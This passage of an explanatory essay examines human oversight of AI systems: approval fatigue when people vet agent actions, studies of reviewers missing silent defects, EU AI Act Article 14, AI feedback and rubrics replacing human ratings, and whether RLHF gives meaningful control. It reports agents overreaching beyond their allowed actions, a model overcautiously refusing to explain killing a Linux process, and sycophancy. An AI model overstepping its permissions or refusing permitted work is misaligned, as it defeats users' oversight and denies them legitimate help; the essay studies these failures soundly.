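That figure alone proves little, because users would have a perfect record if 97% of the proposed actions were harmless and they refused the other 3%. Hyrax, a software blog, summarises better evidence from a test with dangerous commands. Testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, but the classifier's rate stayed flat.

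Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since it also reports that users of auto mode get more work done. In an independent experiment, people did much better, though still not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had to decide on each action approved 96 (40%) of the 238 actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. Each participant faced only seven such actions, so fatigue had less time to set in. The tasks also differed, so the two catch rates aren't directly comparable.

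People can also miss errors while paying attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. The researchers recorded participants' gaze, physiological signals and actions. Participants were often highly confident while missing a silent defect. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed it, and others saw the evidence but misread it.

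A better display does not necessarily make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a computer. People reading its list of steps missed small errors with large consequences. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is arguably a step backwards, because confident reviewers have less reason to check again.

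The approver often lacks the information needed to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users let actions through automatically. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

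An approval is therefore about as ambiguous as a rating. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, and recommends separating what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user intended. A developer who trained an agent on approvals would be rewarding it partly for asking when users are tired.

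Run-time approval can still be useful. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Users see a plan once, before the work begins, and they know better than anyone whether it matches what they wanted. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which draws on developers' own accounts, similarly recommends that agents confirm the goal and scope first, take low-risk actions without asking, ask about risky ones, and provide a way to undo mistakes. However, someone has to notice a mistake before it can be undone, and only 20% of the developers in that study logged or audited what their agents did.

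### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively "during the period in which they are in use". Ratings collected in training, however good, can't meet that requirement.

The Act calls the company that develops a system its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. The provider has to supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can, as appropriate and proportionate:

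- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor how it operates;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The article deals mostly with what the overseer can see and change, but it is stricter about who oversees systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. There are exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

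Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and it doesn't apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the original date of 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* sets out the two groups:

| High-risk systems | Examples | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act | Employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice | 2 December 2027 |
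| Systems in products that fall under Annex I | Medical devices, aviation equipment | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Annex III classifies systems by their intended purpose, so a general chat assistant presumably isn't high-risk just because someone could ask it about a job application. A tool for screening applicants would be covered even if it ran on the same model.

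The clause on automation bias calls for awareness, which may not be enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A clerk who must clear 200 recommendations in a morning may understand automation bias and still approve nearly all of them. The evidence on approval fatigue also suggests this, since the same person, with the same knowledge, catches 17% early in a session and 5% late in it.

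### How much of the training signal is still human

Run-time oversight would matter less if the people who train an assistant firmly controlled its tendencies. But a growing part of the training signal no longer comes directly from people. Developers have at least three substitutes for human comparisons of responses.

The oldest alternative to human ratings is AI feedback. A developer gives a language model a prompt, two answers and instructions for judging them, and the model picks the better one. The developer then trains a reward model on these choices, and the rest of the procedure is the same as in RLHF. A model's label can also carry more information than a human rater's click. If the model puts 80% of its probability on the first answer, the developer can train on 0.8 instead of 1.

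Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, uses a model's judgements instead of human ratings to train for harmlessness. A model first answers harmful requests, criticises its answers under written principles and rewrites them, and the developers train it to imitate the rewritten versions. Then a model compares pairs of answers under the principles, and its judgements become the reward for harmlessness. Anthropic still used human comparisons for helpfulness. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) quotes one of the instructions, which asks for the less harmful answer and the one that a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely give. The paper also cites an estimate that ranking answers with a language model costs a tenth as much as paying people to do it.

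A person wrote that instruction, and the model applies it to every pair it judges. But the instruction doesn't specify what a wise person would say to a teenager asking about diets, so that judgment depends on the model's pretraining and any preference training it has had.

Rubrics are more specific. They break a good answer into items with points attached, and a model checks each item. Take a user who wants to contest a parking fine:

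| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives the deadline for an appeal | 4 |
| Explains what evidence to collect | 3 |
| Includes a draft letter | 2 |
| Stays under 300 words | 1 |

The reward is the total rubric score, so anyone can see where it came from, unlike an ordinary reward model's score. Somebody still has to use judgement to set the right weights. An answer that leaves out the deadline can score 6 out of 10, even though the user may lose the appeal because of that omission. A model can also write the rubric, as in Meta's experiment on sycophancy, which puts people one step further from the scoring.

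The third substitute is a reward from a program that checks the answer. The reward is 1 if a mathematical answer matches the known solution or code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. It doesn't depend on anyone's taste, so a flattering tone earns nothing. People still choose the problems and write many of the tests, and careless choices have consequences, as with the two simple tests that Wen and colleagues used as a reward. A program can't check a letter of condolence this way, and it can only partly check the parking appeal.

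#### What developers disclose

Developers combine these methods. OpenAI trained GPT-4o with several rewards at once, Anthropic still has workers select preferred answers, and Meta derived the main reward for its characters from annotators' rankings.

The companies' accounts show that they still use human judgement, but not how much it influences training. Even with full records, the answer would depend on how one measured that influence. Suppose a developer trains a judging model on 20,000 human comparisons and has it label two million more pairs. Humans would have supplied only about 1% of the labels, but the judging model would have learned nearly everything about the developer's standard from them, including any bias towards long answers, which it would then apply to the other two million pairs.

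Some of the labels counted as human may come from language models. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues point out that underpaid crowdworkers have an incentive to have a language model do their work, and its "preferences" are then treated as human when training the next model.

#### From rating answers to writing rules

One view is that this change improves the human role. Someone who writes a rule has time to think about it, can explain it and can revise it when it fails. With written rules, raters' shared habits, such as preferring longer answers, enter the training data only if the judge has them too. A developer can also invite the public to help write the rules. Ratings already let a small amount of human judgement shape a lot of behaviour, and rules let the same amount shape even more.

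The opposing view is that people now have less influence. Raters see actual answers, including strange ones that people writing rules would not have anticipated. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues similarly argue that the less explicit human input goes into the reward, the fewer chances people have to notice a false answer.

The experiment on agents' permissions offers some indirect evidence for this second view. Among its first 94 participants, those who wrote their own permission rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who judged each action as it came up. However, only 16 people wrote rules, and they were ordinary participants rather than specialists with months to test a specification.

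Human influence has both thinned and moved. InstructGPT's 40 raters had a small but real say in what counted as a good answer. A rater whose comparisons now make up a small part of a mixture has less say, while the few employees who write the principles, choose the weights and approve the rubrics have far more than any rater had. This is probably an improvement for tasks with checkable answers, since tests check code more reliably than a hurried person does. But for advice about a quarrel with a sister, a company's staff and a judging model now determine what counts as a good answer, which a more varied group of people used to help decide. A developer can limit this loss by having people regularly compare answers that the rules scored highly, and changing the rules where people disagree with the scores for good reasons.

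### Whether this amounts to control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and can answer for what it does. Neither condition requires someone to approve each action, so RLHF could in principle meet both.

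It is reasonable to claim that people can control a system by shaping its habits. An employer who trains staff well has considerable control over how they treat customers without listening to every call. But this only works if the habits carry over to new situations, and in experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues, chat-based safety training often failed to achieve that. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object more generally that no training set can cover every context in which safety matters, and that the rare cases it leaves out may be the important ones.

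The case also depends on ratings conveying the right reasons to the model. The critics focus on the three standard criteria of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Anthropic researchers introduced these in 2021 partly because they were "simple and memorable", and a later team at the company mostly let its crowdworkers interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit". The critics argue that workers with that much freedom will tend to apply the values they expect their mostly Western employers to want. The criteria also conflict. For example, a model that has learned to be too cautious may refuse to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer.

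This objection applied more strongly to the methods of 2022 than it does to current ones. Detailed specifications and rubrics remove much of the vagueness, but they also take discretion away from raters and give control to whoever wrote the document.

They also objected that the less harmful of two answers can itself be harmful, and that objection still holds. Raters can't record that both answers are unacceptable if they can only compare them, but they can if they use a rubric with a minimum score. A physician can also do so by refusing to sign.

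Another premise is that people can notice when training has gone wrong and fix it. The GPT-4o rollback gives this some support, although public complaints, not the ratings, prompted it. If the fault had affected a few vulnerable people instead of everyone's conversations, complaints might have taken much longer to accumulate. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues add that outsiders have trouble studying commercial models because companies keep changing them without notice.

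The remaining condition is that somebody can answer for the result. No individual rater can, since nobody can trace an answer to one comparison among thousands, and it would be unfair to blame a contractor who followed the instructions. The developer can, and the paper that proposed the three criteria holds that those who deploy an AI must take responsibility for how they define alignment and how far they achieve it. But the critics observe that the public normally doesn't learn who supplied the preference data. Outsiders may therefore lack the information to hold a company to account, even if it is accountable in principle.

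Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues conclude that feedback training is "woefully insufficient" for safe and ethical AI, though they accept that it has improved language models. Their evidence supports this conclusion better than it would support the claim that RLHF gives people no control. Training on ratings changes what assistants do in directions that people chose. This gives those people partial control, which they exercise in advance and without being present when the assistant answers.

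The critics' alternative comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that treats accidents as failures of a whole system of software, people and institutions. Nancy Leveson, one of the field's pioneers, wrote of a "curse of flexibility", meaning that software can be made to do almost anything, so its makers often can't state what it should and shouldn't do. They therefore want developers to stop relying on large general-purpose models and build smaller ones with limited purposes, so that people can specify and negotiate the safety requirements where the system is used.

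Users would lose a great deal if they gave up general assistants, and the paper doesn't weigh that loss. But a developer can apply the paper's reasoning to one use at a time. The Nolla pilot has a short list of permitted treatments, a physician's veto at the start and targets for loosening that veto, and the company can't disclaim responsibility for harm. A patient who asks a general chat assistant about the same acne gets a reply that ratings and rules made likely, and is the first person to check it.
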